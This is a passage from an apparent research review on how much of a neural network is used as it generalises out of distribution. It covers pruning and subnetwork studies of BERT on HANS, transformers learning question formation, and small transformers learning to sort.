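| All three of these | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |

On each of the four kinds of pair, removing a head outside the core changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points on average. Removing head 0 of layer 4 halved the accuracy on swapped pairs, and removing three of the word-matching heads almost eliminated it.

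These results are hard to reconcile with competing subnetworks, because if the subnetworks competed, deleting the old one after the switch should do little harm. Bhaskar and colleagues propose instead that BERT first learns a few heads that compute simple features, such as which words the sentences share, and then learns further heads that use these features to compute more complex ones, such as who advised whom. The number of heads BERT needs for HANS grows because the later heads depend on the earlier ones and cannot replace them.

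Bhaskar and colleagues point out that removing the three heads together does more damage than the three separate removals added up, but that is the weakest argument for this account. The pattern holds for the swapped pairs (83.1 points against 75.8) and, narrowly, for the preposition pairs (62.4 against 59.9), but not for the "if" pairs (12.9 against 21.1). Greater damage from joint removal could also mean that the three heads partly duplicate one another, so that each can make up for some of the loss of another. The large effect of removing head 0 of layer 4 alone is better evidence that the general solution relies on the core.

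The three heads may also matter less to the heuristic than the name "heuristic core" suggests. Without them, BERT answered "implies" to over 96% of the swapped pairs, and its accuracy on MNLI fell by only 2.9 points. It was still following the heuristic, or something very similar, without three of the heads that were supposed to carry it, so these heads were more important for overcoming the heuristic than for following it. Other heads may match words too, or the MLP layers may be able to judge how similar two sentences are without matching individual words.

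Some heads in the core fit the name better. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed head 10 of layer 10, accuracy rose by 8.1 points on the "if" pairs and 5.4 points on the "verb" pairs. Removing head 11 of layer 8 raised accuracy on the "if" pairs by 4.6 points. These two removals also lowered MNLI accuracy the most, as we would expect if the heads push the model towards the heuristic's answer.

On QQP, eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and five of them also belong to the MNLI core. Removing head 0 of layer 4 again did the most damage, cutting accuracy on PAWS from 14.8% to 3.3%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads may already have matched words before fine-tuning.

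If so, the core might consist of general-purpose attention heads that BERT uses for many tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives preliminary evidence of such heads in Llama-3.2-3B, a larger language model. Of three heads that the model used across different tasks, two attended to the relevant words whatever the task, and the third attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token. If BERT's core is similar, the heuristic and the better solution may both use word matching that existed before either of them. The better solution would still need extra heads, but it would not extend the heuristic. Examining the same heads in BERT before fine-tuning would help decide between these readings.

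### RoBERTa and GPT-2

RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text, and it generalises much better. Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned it in the same way, and it scored 99.4% on the swapped pairs, 93.2% on the preposition pairs, 83.1% on the "if" pairs and 72.6% on the "verb" pairs. Effective size on HANS again rose as the model generalised.

Twelve subnetworks at 50% sparsity scored between 84.1% and 85.8% on MNLI, compared with 87.5% for the full model. On the swapped pairs they scored between 46.0% and 87.0%, each at least twelve points below the full model. Because the full model is good at all four kinds of pair, this is clearer evidence than the BERT result that half the components are too few, at least for subnetworks this search can find.

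Eleven heads appeared in all twelve subnetworks and in subnetworks from before the model generalised. Removing one of them usually did more damage than removing a head outside this group, but the effects were smaller than in BERT. Removing the most important one, head 11 of layer 6, lowered accuracy on the swapped pairs from 99.4% to 89.8%.

The results for GPT-2, which reads text from left to right, are less consistent. After ten epochs, it scored above 30% on only one kind of non-implied pair, the "if" pairs, where it reached 47.4%. Effective size rose with accuracy, but the sparser subnetworks did better than the larger ones. Twelve subnetworks averaged 26.9% on the "if" pairs at 40% sparsity and 33.9% at 60%. One of the sparser ones scored 51.9%, above the full model's 47.4%.

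When removing components can raise accuracy, the highest sparsity that passes the test is a poor measure of how many components the behaviour requires. A subnetwork may match the full model's accuracy because two errors cancel out.

On pairs where the first sentence does imply the second, GPT-2's accuracy fell slightly late in training, and effective size rose a little. Sparser subnetworks also did worse on these pairs. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned heuristics for answering "does not imply" as well as for answering "implies".

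Their ablations fit this suggestion. Twelve heads appeared in all the GPT-2 subnetworks. Removing each of ten of these heads changed accuracy on the "if" pairs and on similar pairs with "since" in opposite directions. The correct answers differ because an "if" clause leaves open whether the main statement is true, while a "since" clause does not. For instance, removing head 5 of layer 5 raised accuracy on the "if" pairs by 10.2 points and lowered it on the "since" pairs by 3.7. Removing these heads seems to change how often the model answers "implies", without making it better at distinguishing the two cases.

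The same problem could affect the BERT curves, because their OOD data consist only of pairs for which "implies" is wrong. A model that becomes more likely to answer "does not imply" will score higher on these pairs even if it understands sentence structure no better. BERT's steady accuracy on MNLI limits how large this effect can be. Measuring effective size on HANS pairs of both types, those for which "implies" is right and those for which it is wrong, would guard against the problem better.

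### A rise that is partly built into the measure

Some of the increase in OOD effective size would occur whatever happened inside the network. While the full model follows the heuristic, any subnetwork that also follows it counts as faithful on HANS. In principle, even a network with every component removed could count as faithful, because it would give the same answer to every pair and that answer might be "implies".

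Once BERT gets most of the swapped pairs right, a faithful subnetwork must also get most of them right. The subnetwork measured late in training would therefore probably be larger even if BERT had switched to a completely separate rule.

The mixture of MNLI and HANS does not solve this. Suppose the early model scores 83% on MNLI and 1% on HANS, for an average of 42%. A subnetwork that scores 77% and 1% has an average of 39%, which is within the tolerance, although it would fail a test on MNLI alone. The mixture therefore allows a six-point loss on MNLI at the early checkpoint, which can make the effective size at that checkpoint look smaller than it would if measured on MNLI alone.

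To compare effective size fairly between two checkpoints, it should be measured on a dataset where the network performs equally well at both. In the parity experiments, the training examples met this condition, and effective size fell on them. In the BERT experiments, held-out MNLI pairs came closest to meeting it, and effective size hardly changed on them.

The measure does not guarantee the result at the final checkpoint. If BERT had replaced its heuristic with a compact rule, a small subnetwork containing that rule should have matched the full model on HANS. Bhaskar and colleagues found no such subnetwork with fewer than 70% of the components, although half were enough for MNLI. Comparing the two datasets at one checkpoint avoids the problem with the early measurements, and it supports the view that BERT uses more of its components on HANS than on MNLI. The strength of this evidence depends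 on whether the search could find a small subnetwork that generalises, if one existed.

### What the masks were trained to preserve

The paper does not state which examples Bhaskar and colleagues used to train the masks, but their code repository, *Heuristic Core*, suggests they used only the original tasks. Its instructions for pruning the MNLI model take the heads' average outputs from the training dataset, then run a script that closely follows the standard one for fine-tuning on MNLI or QQP, with no mention of HANS or PAWS at this stage. The results also support this reading, because subnetworks at the same sparsity ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% on one kind of pair. They would probably not have varied so widely if the searches had tried to match the full model's answers on HANS.

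If the masks did come from the original training data alone, almost nothing in the search favoured keeping a head that matters only on HANS. Removing such a head would change the model's answers on MNLI only for the rare counterexamples, which are one pair in 540 and so have little influence on the mask. The search might therefore remove a crucial head early and keep dozens that do nothing for HANS, which would make the OOD effective size too high, possibly by a wide margin.

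This error would also grow during fine-tuning. Before BERT generalises, it gives the heuristic's answer on HANS, and a mask that preserves its behaviour on MNLI also preserves the heuristic. Once it generalises, its behaviour on HANS depends partly on heads that the search can remove. Measured effective size could therefore rise steeply even if the smallest subnetwork that generalises were much smaller than the one the search finds.

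A more direct test would train the masks to match the full model on both MNLI and HANS inputs, then check them on other HANS pairs. This would not require correct labels, because the search compares the subnetwork's outputs with the full model's. If effective size on HANS still rose to 70% or more, the conclusion would be much better supported.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment in *A Win-win Deal*. They froze the weights of a fine-tuned BERT and trained masks on a combination of MNLI and HANS examples. Subnetworks that kept between 30% and 80% of the weights scored nearly 100% on held-out HANS pairs, far better than the full model, and stayed close to it on MNLI.

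However, this does not mean that the effective size on HANS is 30%. A subnetwork that scores nearly 100% is not faithful to a model that scores much lower. Also, Bhaskar and colleagues masked 156 components, whereas Liu and colleagues masked about 84 million individual weights and used the correct labels. A mask that large has enough capacity to learn the task itself. HANS is also easy to learn from examples because its sentences follow a handful of templates. Tu and colleagues found that models trained directly on about 12,000 HANS pairs soon got everything right.

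In the same paper, Liu and colleagues trained masks on BERT before any fine-tuning. These subnetworks also had very high accuracy on HANS, although they did worse on MNLI. Since BERT had not yet learned either task, this suggests that much of the solution came from training the masks.

They also trained masks without any HANS examples, using an objective that gives less weight to training pairs that a simple word-overlap model already gets right. The resulting subnetworks beat the full fine-tuned model on HANS at sparsities from 20% to 70%. In RoBERTa, a subnetwork with half the weights scored 75.2%, compared with 68.3% for the full model. The subnetwork a search finds therefore depends strongly on its objective, which is a reason to doubt that Bhaskar and colleagues' searches came close to the true minimum on HANS.

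*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) found a similar gap in a small transformer that translates English into Japanese. In its training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects. The full model correctly translated 47.0% of test sentences in which they described indirect objects. A subnetwork, selected by a mask trained on other sentences of the test type, correctly translated 91.4% and kept 99.8% accuracy on familiar sentences. Part of its success did not depend on sentence structure, so its high accuracy on the test sentences does not show that it had learned the intended rule.

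### Low accuracy on PAWS

The curves for QQP and PAWS add less support than a second task normally would. After fine-tuning, BERT got only 14.8% of the PAWS pairs right. A subnetwork that always follows the heuristic gets none right, so it scores only 14.8 points below the full model, and the three-point tolerance covers a fifth of that gap. Small variations between searches can therefore change the effective size considerably.

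Tu and colleagues' BERT models also had low accuracy, averaging 36.1% on a smaller PAWS test in which 28.2% of the pairs have the same meaning. If the models got all of those pairs right, they got only about 11% of the rest right. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2, and even models trained on PAWS examples struggled to reach 90% accuracy.

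By the end of training, BERT had therefore learned at best a small correction to the heuristic on PAWS. The rise in effective size shows that pruning easily damaged even this correction, but it does not measure how much of BERT a real solution to PAWS would use.

### One fine-tuned model per task

Each search used several seeds, but the curves for BERT on HANS follow a single fine-tuning run. McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERT models had accuracies between 0% and 66.2% on pairs with subject and object swapped. The model Bhaskar and colleagues studied reached 86.7%, higher than any of the hundred. *UNMASK* (2026) reports much weaker generalisation from ordinary fine-tuning. Over three seeds, BERT's accuracy averaged 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three groups of HANS pairs for which "implies" is the wrong answer.

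An experimenter could use this variation by measuring effective size in many runs that differ only in their seed and comparing those that generalise with those that don't. If effective size on HANS rose only in the runs that generalised, and rose more in those that generalised better, the link between effective size and generalisation would be much firmer. If a different count of components, one that doesn't depend on HANS accuracy, also rose in the runs that never generalised, the growth might simply result from longer fine-tuning.

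*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) trains language models first on artificial languages with strict grammatical rules and then on natural language, and uses Bhaskar and colleagues' pruning method to find the attention heads that matter for the artificial language. After training on natural language, a subnetwork of these heads still predicted text better than the remaining heads did, but not as well as the full model. The network had kept its early heads in use and added others, as in the heuristic-core account. But the experiment does not track effective size over time, and the early heads supported useful grammar rather than a misleading shortcut.

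Bhaskar and colleagues studied only tasks in which the model chooses between a few labels for a pair of texts, because the heuristics for such tasks are easy to define. Open-ended writing may have no single heuristic whose failure marks the start of generalisation. Their models had about 117 to 125 million parameters, and they warn that models with seven billion or more might generalise differently.

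## Small transformers trained on ambiguous grammar: two rules in one network

BERT may have used several rules at once on HANS, and it may have learned some of them during pretraining. Question formation is a more controlled test because a small transformer starts from random weights and trains on sentences that fit two known rules equally well, so only the OOD test shows which rule it follows. Pruning experiments suggest that one network can contain both rules, and that the general rule can be present well before it determines the network's answers.

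### Which auxiliary to move

The network turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb (*do*, *does*, *don't* or *doesn't*) to the front. For example, "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" The network can get this right with either a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary wherever it appears.

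The rules disagree when a clause with its own auxiliary comes between the subject and the main verb. Given "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule produces "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" The OOD test consists entirely of questions made from such sentences, which never appear in the training data. Researchers score only the first word of the network's question, so a network following the linear rule gets 0%, one following the hierarchical rule gets 100%, and one picking an auxiliary at random gets about 25%.

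Half of the 100,000 training examples are questions. In the other half, the network has to copy a statement. A marker after each statement indicates which task to do. The statements for copying include sentences like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing, so the network is trained on sentences of the OOD kind, but never on questions made from them.

### A late rise in OOD accuracy

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers on this task for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds at each depth. At the best depth, average OOD accuracy was still below 40% when ID accuracy levelled off, but rose to nearly 90% by the end of training. They call this late rise structural grokking. Earlier researchers had stopped training when ID accuracy levelled off and concluded that ordinary transformers do not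 learn the hierarchical rule. As with BERT, the networks start with a shallow rule rather than memorised examples.

Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep networks failed, or succeeded only occasionally. To find out why, Murty and colleagues calculated several internal measures every 3,000 steps. In every network, the weights grew and attention became sparser, meaning that heads concentrated on fewer tokens. The shallow networks ended up with the largest weights and the sparsest attention but never learned the hierarchical rule, so neither measure could predict success.

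A measure called tree-structuredness did better. It describes how closely a network that combines words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, could approximate the transformer's internal computation. It was highest at the depth that generalised best on both question formation and a verb-tense task. However, the comparison covered only three depths. Tree-structuredness also rose in networks that never generalised, so a rise within one training run does not show that the network has switched rules.

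None of these is a measure of effective model size. Attention sparsity is different from the sparsity of a pruned network, because a head that attends to a single word may be essential or may do nothing useful.

### The linear rule is not always simpler

Training sometimes moves a network away from the linear rule, even though that rule looks like the simpler of the two. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) suggest that this happens because language modelling requires the network to predict every word of both the statement and the question, and knowledge of sentence structure may help throughout.

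They compared language modelling with four other training objectives, such as predicting only the output sentence or only the missing auxiliary. Nearly all the networks got close to 100% on ID data, but only language modelling gave high OOD accuracy on all five tasks they tried. On question formation, its OOD accuracy averaged about 75% over five seeds, and some seeds reached 100%.

Ahuja and colleagues also compared the two rules as descriptions of whole sentences, using a simpler task in which the network chooses a singular or plural verb. Under the linear rule, the verb agrees with the most recent noun. Under the hierarchical rule, it agrees with its subject. The researchers wrote a grammar for each rule by hand. To generate 18 types of sentence, the hierarchical grammar needed 21 production rules (steps for building a sentence) and the linear grammar needed 22. To generate 180 types,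 the hierarchical grammar needed 38 and the linear grammar needed 63.

They then scored each grammar $G$ by its posterior probability given the sentence types $D$ in the training data:

$$p(G \mid D) \propto p(D \mid G)\, p(G)$$

The first factor measures how well the grammar fits the data, and the second is higher for shorter grammars. With 120 sentence types in the training data, the logarithm of the product of the two was −1006 for the hierarchical grammar and −1235 for the linear one. Transformers trained on the same data followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. With only 12 types, a cruder grammar that lets any category of word follow any other scored better than both, and the transformers preferred neither rule.

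The result comes from only two datasets, and the length of a grammar is a poor guide to how many attention heads a network needs to apply it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a heuristic always needs fewer components than the general rule. A heuristic may be shorter than the rule when it covers one decision, but longer when it is part of a description of the whole sentence.

### One checkpoint, pruned in three ways

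To look for the two rules inside a network, Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers with six layers of eight heads, then froze the weights and learned a gate for each of the 48 heads. Bhaskar and colleagues also froze the weights and used the same kind of random gate in their work on BERT. But Ahuja and colleagues trained the gates on correct answers rather than the full network's outputs, replaced the output of a removed head with zeros, and used a fixed penalty on open gates instead of a target sparsity.

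They ran this search with three different goals. The table shows the results for a checkpoint from step 15,000, when the network was still making mostly linear-rule errors.

| Goal of the search | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| No pruning (full network) | 30% |
| Answer the training questions correctly | 23% |
| Answer 100 OOD questions correctly | 100% |
| Answer the training questions correctly and the OOD questions wrongly | 0% |

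The search on training questions removed about 80% of the heads and preserved ID accuracy. But it lowered OOD accuracy by seven points, so the subnetwork would fail a three-point test of faithfulness on OOD data. The search on 100 OOD questions, only by removing heads, turned a network that got most OOD questions wrong into one that got them all right. The last subnetwork in the table still scored 100% on ID data, so it behaved exactly like the linear rule.

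Ahuja and colleagues repeated the three searches on checkpoints taken every 1,000 steps. They first found a linear-rule subnetwork at about step 6,000. By about step 9,000 they could also find a subnetwork that scored 100% on the OOD test, although the full network scored only 5%. They could find both subnetworks until training ended at step 300,000, except that some searches for the linear-rule subnetwork failed in the first third of training. In the parity networks, by contrast, the neurons that dominated early in training later became inactive. Ahuja and colleagues got similar results on verb tenses and on the task of choosing a singular or plural verb.

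They describe the two subnetworks as competitors, but finding both does not show that they are separate. The subnetworks might share most of their heads, as BERT's subnetworks share the heuristic core, and differ in a few that determine which rule the network follows. One test would be to remove the heads that belong only to the linear-rule subnetwork from a final network that still makes some OOD errors. If the two subnetworks compete, this should reduce the errors.

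### Could the mask have supplied the rule?

A search that raises accuracy from 5% to 100% might have created the rule rather than found it. A mask with 48 gates holds at most 48 bits, far too few to store the answers to 10,000 test questions, but it could still combine parts of the network in a way that training never did. Ahuja and colleagues ran all three searches on networks with random weights, and none succeeded. This shows that the searches depend on structure that random networks lack, but a trained network could provide that structure without already containing the rule.

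Their experiments with less ambiguous training data are a better check, because those networks are also trained. In one, they added 10,000 questions that fit only the hierarchical rule. The full network generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps, and the search for a linear-rule subnetwork failed. Across 128 combinations of pruning settings, the lowest OOD accuracy was 25%, the level of guessing. So the search cannot produce a linear-rule subnetwork from every trained network.

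In the opposite experiment, they added 10,000 questions that fit only the linear rule and found no subnetwork that was fully accurate on both ID and OOD questions. Some subnetworks did fairly well on the OOD questions but very badly on the ID ones. A subnetwork could get this result by moving the last auxiliary, which is correct for the walrus who doesn't sing but wrong for the dogs that do wait. High OOD accuracy is therefore evidence of the hierarchical rule only if ID accuracy is also high.

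The number of heads also mattered. Networks with 4 or 16 heads per layer contained both subnetworks, like those with eight. With one head per layer, the searches on average found neither, even though the full networks scored about 70% on the OOD test, compared with 60% for those with four heads. Ahuja and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps each head contributes to both rules, in which case removing whole heads could not separate them. These networks have only six heads in total, so an experimenter could try all 64 masks to rule out a failure of the search, and then put gates on smaller components.

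### Runs that switch back

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) show in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that the late switch depends on the sentences that the network only has to copy. They kept the questions the same, varied the copied statements and trained 50 seeds on each version of the data. When no copied statement had a clause between the subject and the main verb, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When every copied statement had one, the networks strongly favoured that rule. ID accuracy was 100% in every case.

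In many runs trained on a mixture of copied statements, OOD accuracy kept swinging up and down while ID accuracy stayed constant. The other runs settled at an OOD accuracy of either 0% or 100%. Qin and colleagues argue that competition between parts of the training data also causes structural grokking, and that without this competition a network learns one rule or the other straight away.

When the copied statements had fewer than five sentence structures, networks applied the hierarchical rule to those structures but not to new ones. With between five and twenty, training was unstable, and with fifty or more, networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

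An average over seeds can therefore fail to match any of the trained networks. An average OOD accuracy of 75% may come from several runs near 100% and one near 0%, and an average effective size could hide similar differences. The unstable runs are also an unusually good test of whether effective size merely grows with longer training. If effective size rose and fell with OOD accuracy within a single run, that explanation would be much less likely.

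### Faithful and successful subnetworks

At step 9,000, the subnetwork that scores 100% is not faithful to a network that scores 5%. It doesn't count towards effective size as defined earlier, because that definition asks for the smallest part that reproduces what the network does now. A different quantity is the size of the smallest part that does the task well:

$$T_\tau(f, D) = \min_m \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \;:\; A(f_m, D) \ge \tau \right\}$$

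Here $\tau$ is the required accuracy, such as 97%. The definition does not include the full network's accuracy. If no subnetwork reaches $\tau$, the size is undefined. A subnetwork that reaches $\tau$ is called successful, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose that at step 9,000 the network's OOD answers are nearly all wrong. Eight heads are enough to reproduce those answers, and the smallest successful subnetwork has 20 heads. By the end of training, the full network scores 100%, and the same 20 heads are the smallest subnetwork that scores within three points of it. The smallest faithful subnetwork has grown from 8 heads to 20, while the smallest successful one still has 20. Someone who saw only the growth from 8 to 20 might conclude that the network had developed 12 heads' worth of new computation between the two checkpoints, when it had only started to use a subnetwork it already had.

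These head counts are invented. Ahuja and colleagues report the accuracy of their subnetworks at each checkpoint but not how the number of heads changed, so their curves do not show whether effective size rises or falls on this task.

Testing whether effective size changes when a network starts to generalise requires the faithful measure, because the claim is about the whole network's behaviour. To find when the ability to generalise first forms, researchers need the successful measure and controls like those of Ahuja and colleagues. This ability can form long before the full network generalises, and the full network may never behave like the successful subnetwork. For example, the networks with four heads per layer contained a successful subnetwork but averaged only 60% on the OOD test.

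Bhaskar and colleagues used the faithful measure, so the rise they found in BERT is compatible with two explanations. As the model improved on HANS, it may have developed new mechanisms, or it may have begun to use heads that could already do the task. Searching BERT's early checkpoints for a subnetwork that succeeds on HANS, with the same controls, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Progress that the full model's accuracy hides

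Kumon and Yanaka tracked successful subnetworks over 500 epochs of training in their English-to-Japanese translation model. The subnetworks' accuracy on the OOD sentences kept rising, while the full model's improved only slightly. The masks had the same form at every checkpoint, so the improvement must come at least partly from changes in the model's weights. On a second task, turning sentences into logical formulas, the two accuracies were much closer together, though the full model still finished at 55.3% and the subnetwork at 91.2%.

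The subnetwork's success depended only partly on sentence structure. Kumon and Yanaka erased from the model's internal vectors the information about how phrases such as "in the room" attach to indirect objects, so that no linear classifier could recover it. A subnetwork that relied on sentence structure should then have failed completely, but in translation the actual subnetwork lost some accuracy, and much less than when they erased all information about where phrases begin and end.

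With this erasure, accuracy hardly changed after about epoch 200, while the intact subnetwork kept improving. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the model learned a shortcut early and a solution based on sentence structure more gradually. The size of a successful subnetwork may therefore partly reflect a shortcut that happens to work on the OOD data.

Their masks covered individual weights and usually kept 50% to 70% of those in each layer, so they could hold far more information than 48 gates. Even so, they could not produce every behaviour. When the phrase was attached to the subject, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup", the full model got almost nothing right on either task. The subnetworks averaged 57.0% on translation, with large differences between seeds, and only 12.4% on logical formulas.

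### Heads that predict which rule a network follows

A search for a successful subnetwork needs OOD examples. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict OOD behaviour from ID data alone. They trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets. Every training sequence was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify them all correctly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The OOD sequences, such as "())(", had equal numbers in the wrong order. All the networks got at least 99% of ID sequences right, but they followed different rules on the OOD ones.

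Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that track nesting. At some points in a badly nested sequence, more brackets have closed than opened. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated these points from the rest in at least 80% of the ID sequences that contained both. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head gave the nesting rule's answer on more than half of the OOD sequences (precision). Of all the networks that did so, 68% had a hierarchical head (recall). No one-layer network had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

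Some of this could reflect the training settings, since depth and weight decay also affected which rule a network learned. Li and colleagues therefore measured how often a predictor based on the settings and one based on the heads ranked a network that followed the nesting rule above one that didn't. On held-out networks, the settings predictor was right 95% of the time and the heads predictor 85%. When the held-out networks had a combination of depth and weight decay not used to fit the predictors, the settings predictor fell to 54%, close to chance, and the heads predictor to 73%.

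In 79 networks trained on question formation, Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the main verb's auxiliary on ID sentences. Having such a head predicted the hierarchical rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. Since 59 of the networks had one, these figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 followed the rule. Knowing that a network has the head therefore raises the chance that it follows the rule only from about 67% to 76%.

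A head that predicts which rule a network follows does not necessarily help the network apply that rule. Li and colleagues tested this in the bracket networks by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This lowered OOD accuracy in networks with heads that picked out the nesting errors in OOD sequences, but tended to raise it in networks with heads that attended to the other positions, even though these heads were also more common in networks that followed the nesting rule. In the question-formation networks, making the predictive heads attend uniformly changed average OOD accuracy by less than one point.

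These heads would contribute differently to a count of components. If removing a head raises OOD accuracy, the smallest successful subnetwork can omit it, but a faithful subnetwork may need it to reproduce the full network's errors. A head whose removal changes nothing need not be in either subnetwork, even if it predicts the rule well.

In the bracket networks, a rule could also affect OOD answers without being visible on ID data. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 judged OOD sequences by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this rule for ID sequences, because it misclassifies half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. None of the networks trained with weight decay behaved this way. An effective size measured on ID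 data could miss such a leftover rule.

By contrast, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that, in larger language models, the most robust predictors of a correct answer were features with a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour. The tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. Huang, Tao and colleagues predicted whether individual outputs would be correct, whereas Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole network would follow. Features that merely accompany a rule may therefore be more useful for comparing networks than for judging single answers.

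## Experiments that change how much of a network is used

Effective size and OOD accuracy can rise together during training without either causing the other, for example because longer training raises both. A more direct test is to change how much of a network is used and then measure its OOD accuracy. Some researchers choose initial weights that lead a network to use more or fewer of its layers, and others remove parts of a trained network. Either change can raise or lower OOD accuracy, depending on the task and, when parts are removed, on which ones.

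### Steering a network towards one layer or two

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues gave small transformers two attention layers for tasks that need only one. In the main task of *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, the network reads 16 different whole numbers in random order and writes them out from smallest to largest. Each layer has one attention head followed by an MLP. The network gets no information about a number's position in the list, because that would limit it to lists of the training length.

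The trained networks all sort lists of 16 numbers, but only some still do so without the second attention layer. The networks that need both layers can also sort lists many times longer than those in training, whereas the networks that need only the first layer make more and more mistakes as the lists grow.

So far this is only a correlation, because the random initial weights affect both how many layers a network uses and everything else it learns. Gatmiry and colleagues therefore changed the scale (the standard deviation) of the initial weights in one layer at a time, and trained networks with 100 random seeds in each condition.

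| Initial scale, layer 1 | Initial scale, layer 2 | Networks that use both layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |

Most of the steered networks generalised as expected, with those that used both layers sorting longer lists and those that used one failing to. Such a small change in the initial weights is unlikely to affect performance on long lists in some other way, so this is good evidence that the solution a network learns causes the difference in generalisation.

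Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger initial weights receives larger corrections and so learns first. If the first layer solves the task before the second learns anything useful, little error remains to train the second. The idea resembles the theory of small initial weights, in which units come into use a few at a time.

With layer 2 at 0.013, some networks needed both layers but still did worse than the others on long lists. In the worst of them, the second layer seemed to do more of the computation, with a less clear division between the two layers.

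Using more than two layers brought no obvious benefit either. Among 50 four-layer networks trained with different seeds, with all layers starting at the same scale, some needed two layers, some three and some all four. When the initial scale of the last three layers was halved, 14 of 50 networks could run on the first layer alone. Those 14 failed on longer lists, while all the networks that used more than one layer succeeded.

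The result also depends on whether network use is measured in layers or in heads. When each layer had two heads, networks that could do without the second layer still sorted long lists. Networks with a single layer of two heads also sorted long lists, and removing either head destroyed most of their accuracy. These single-layer networks use no more layers than the networks that failed, but they use two heads, like the two-layer networks that succeeded.

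Making a network bigger can reduce the number of layers it uses. When Gatmiry and colleagues varied the length of the vector that represents each number, every network with vectors of length 32 used both layers, and none with vectors of length 80 did. They suggest that longer vectors make it easier for one layer to tell the numbers apart.

### Which mistakes become common

Longer lists are harder partly because their numbers are closer together. If a list contains $K$ different numbers between 1 and $N$, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

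$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

With $N = 256$, the average gap is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers and about 4 for a list of 64. A list of 256 numbers contains every number, so all its gaps are 1.

Networks that use one layer have trouble with small gaps between numbers, even at the training length. For example, they fail on 16 consecutive numbers in random order. Such lists almost never occur in training, so the weakness hardly affects ID accuracy, but it matters more as the lists get longer.

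In networks that use both layers, the first layer tends to handle small gaps and the second larger ones. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by forcing the first layer to attend to a number of their choice, while leaving the second layer's input unchanged. This changed the network's answer less often when the gap was larger. They also removed the second layer and scored only the steps where the next number was one higher than the current one. Most of the two-layer networks still got all of these steps right.

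The second layer is therefore often unnecessary for the small gaps that fill longer lists. It may help mainly during training, by handling the larger gaps so that the first layer can specialise in small ones. If so, effective size could be smaller on OOD data than on training data, even in a network that generalises because it learned to use both layers. On a list of consecutive numbers, such a network might need only its first layer.

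The first layer is also more selective in these networks. On lists of the training length, it gives noticeable attention to about 1.5 numbers at each step, compared with 3.6 in the networks that use one layer. On lists eight times as long, the figures are 3.1 and 8.7. For medium gaps, Gatmiry and colleagues found evidence that the first layer gives the second layer a rough upper limit for the next number, which narrows the second layer's search.

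The result is the opposite on a closely related task, finding the smallest number in a list. The training lists again have 16 numbers, but the numbers run from 1 to 4,096 and can repeat. The networks that use one layer do better on longer lists. Those that use both layers get worse when many numbers are close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists.

Networks that use one layer have a different weakness, which is repeated numbers. An attention head gives each number a share of its attention in proportion to $e^a$, where $a$ is the number's score. Suppose the minimum has score $a_1$, and each of $n$ copies of the second-smallest number has score $a_2$. The minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

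$$e^{a_1} > n e^{a_2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_1 - a_2 > \log n$$

The minimum's score must be higher by at least 0.7 with two copies and 2.3 with ten. A second layer may help make this distinction.

Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that a solution generalises if the inputs it fails on stay rare under the distribution shift. The one-layer solution to sorting fails on inputs that become common, as does the two-layer solution to minimum-finding. Neither a solution's simplicity nor the number of layers it uses is enough to predict whether it will generalise.

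The explanation is less complete for minimum-finding. Repeats also become more common in longer lists, from an average of 0.03 equal pairs in a list of 16 numbers to about eight in a list of 256. Only repeats near the minimum should matter, so the argument depends on how often these occur compared with crowding near the minimum. The steering experiment covers only sorting, so the evidence for minimum-finding is a comparison of seeds that all started at the same scale.

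A third task, making change by always taking the largest coin that fits, gave a weaker version of the sorting result. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to perform better on larger sets of coins, but the networks did not form two clear groups.

### Pruned image classifiers on noisy pictures

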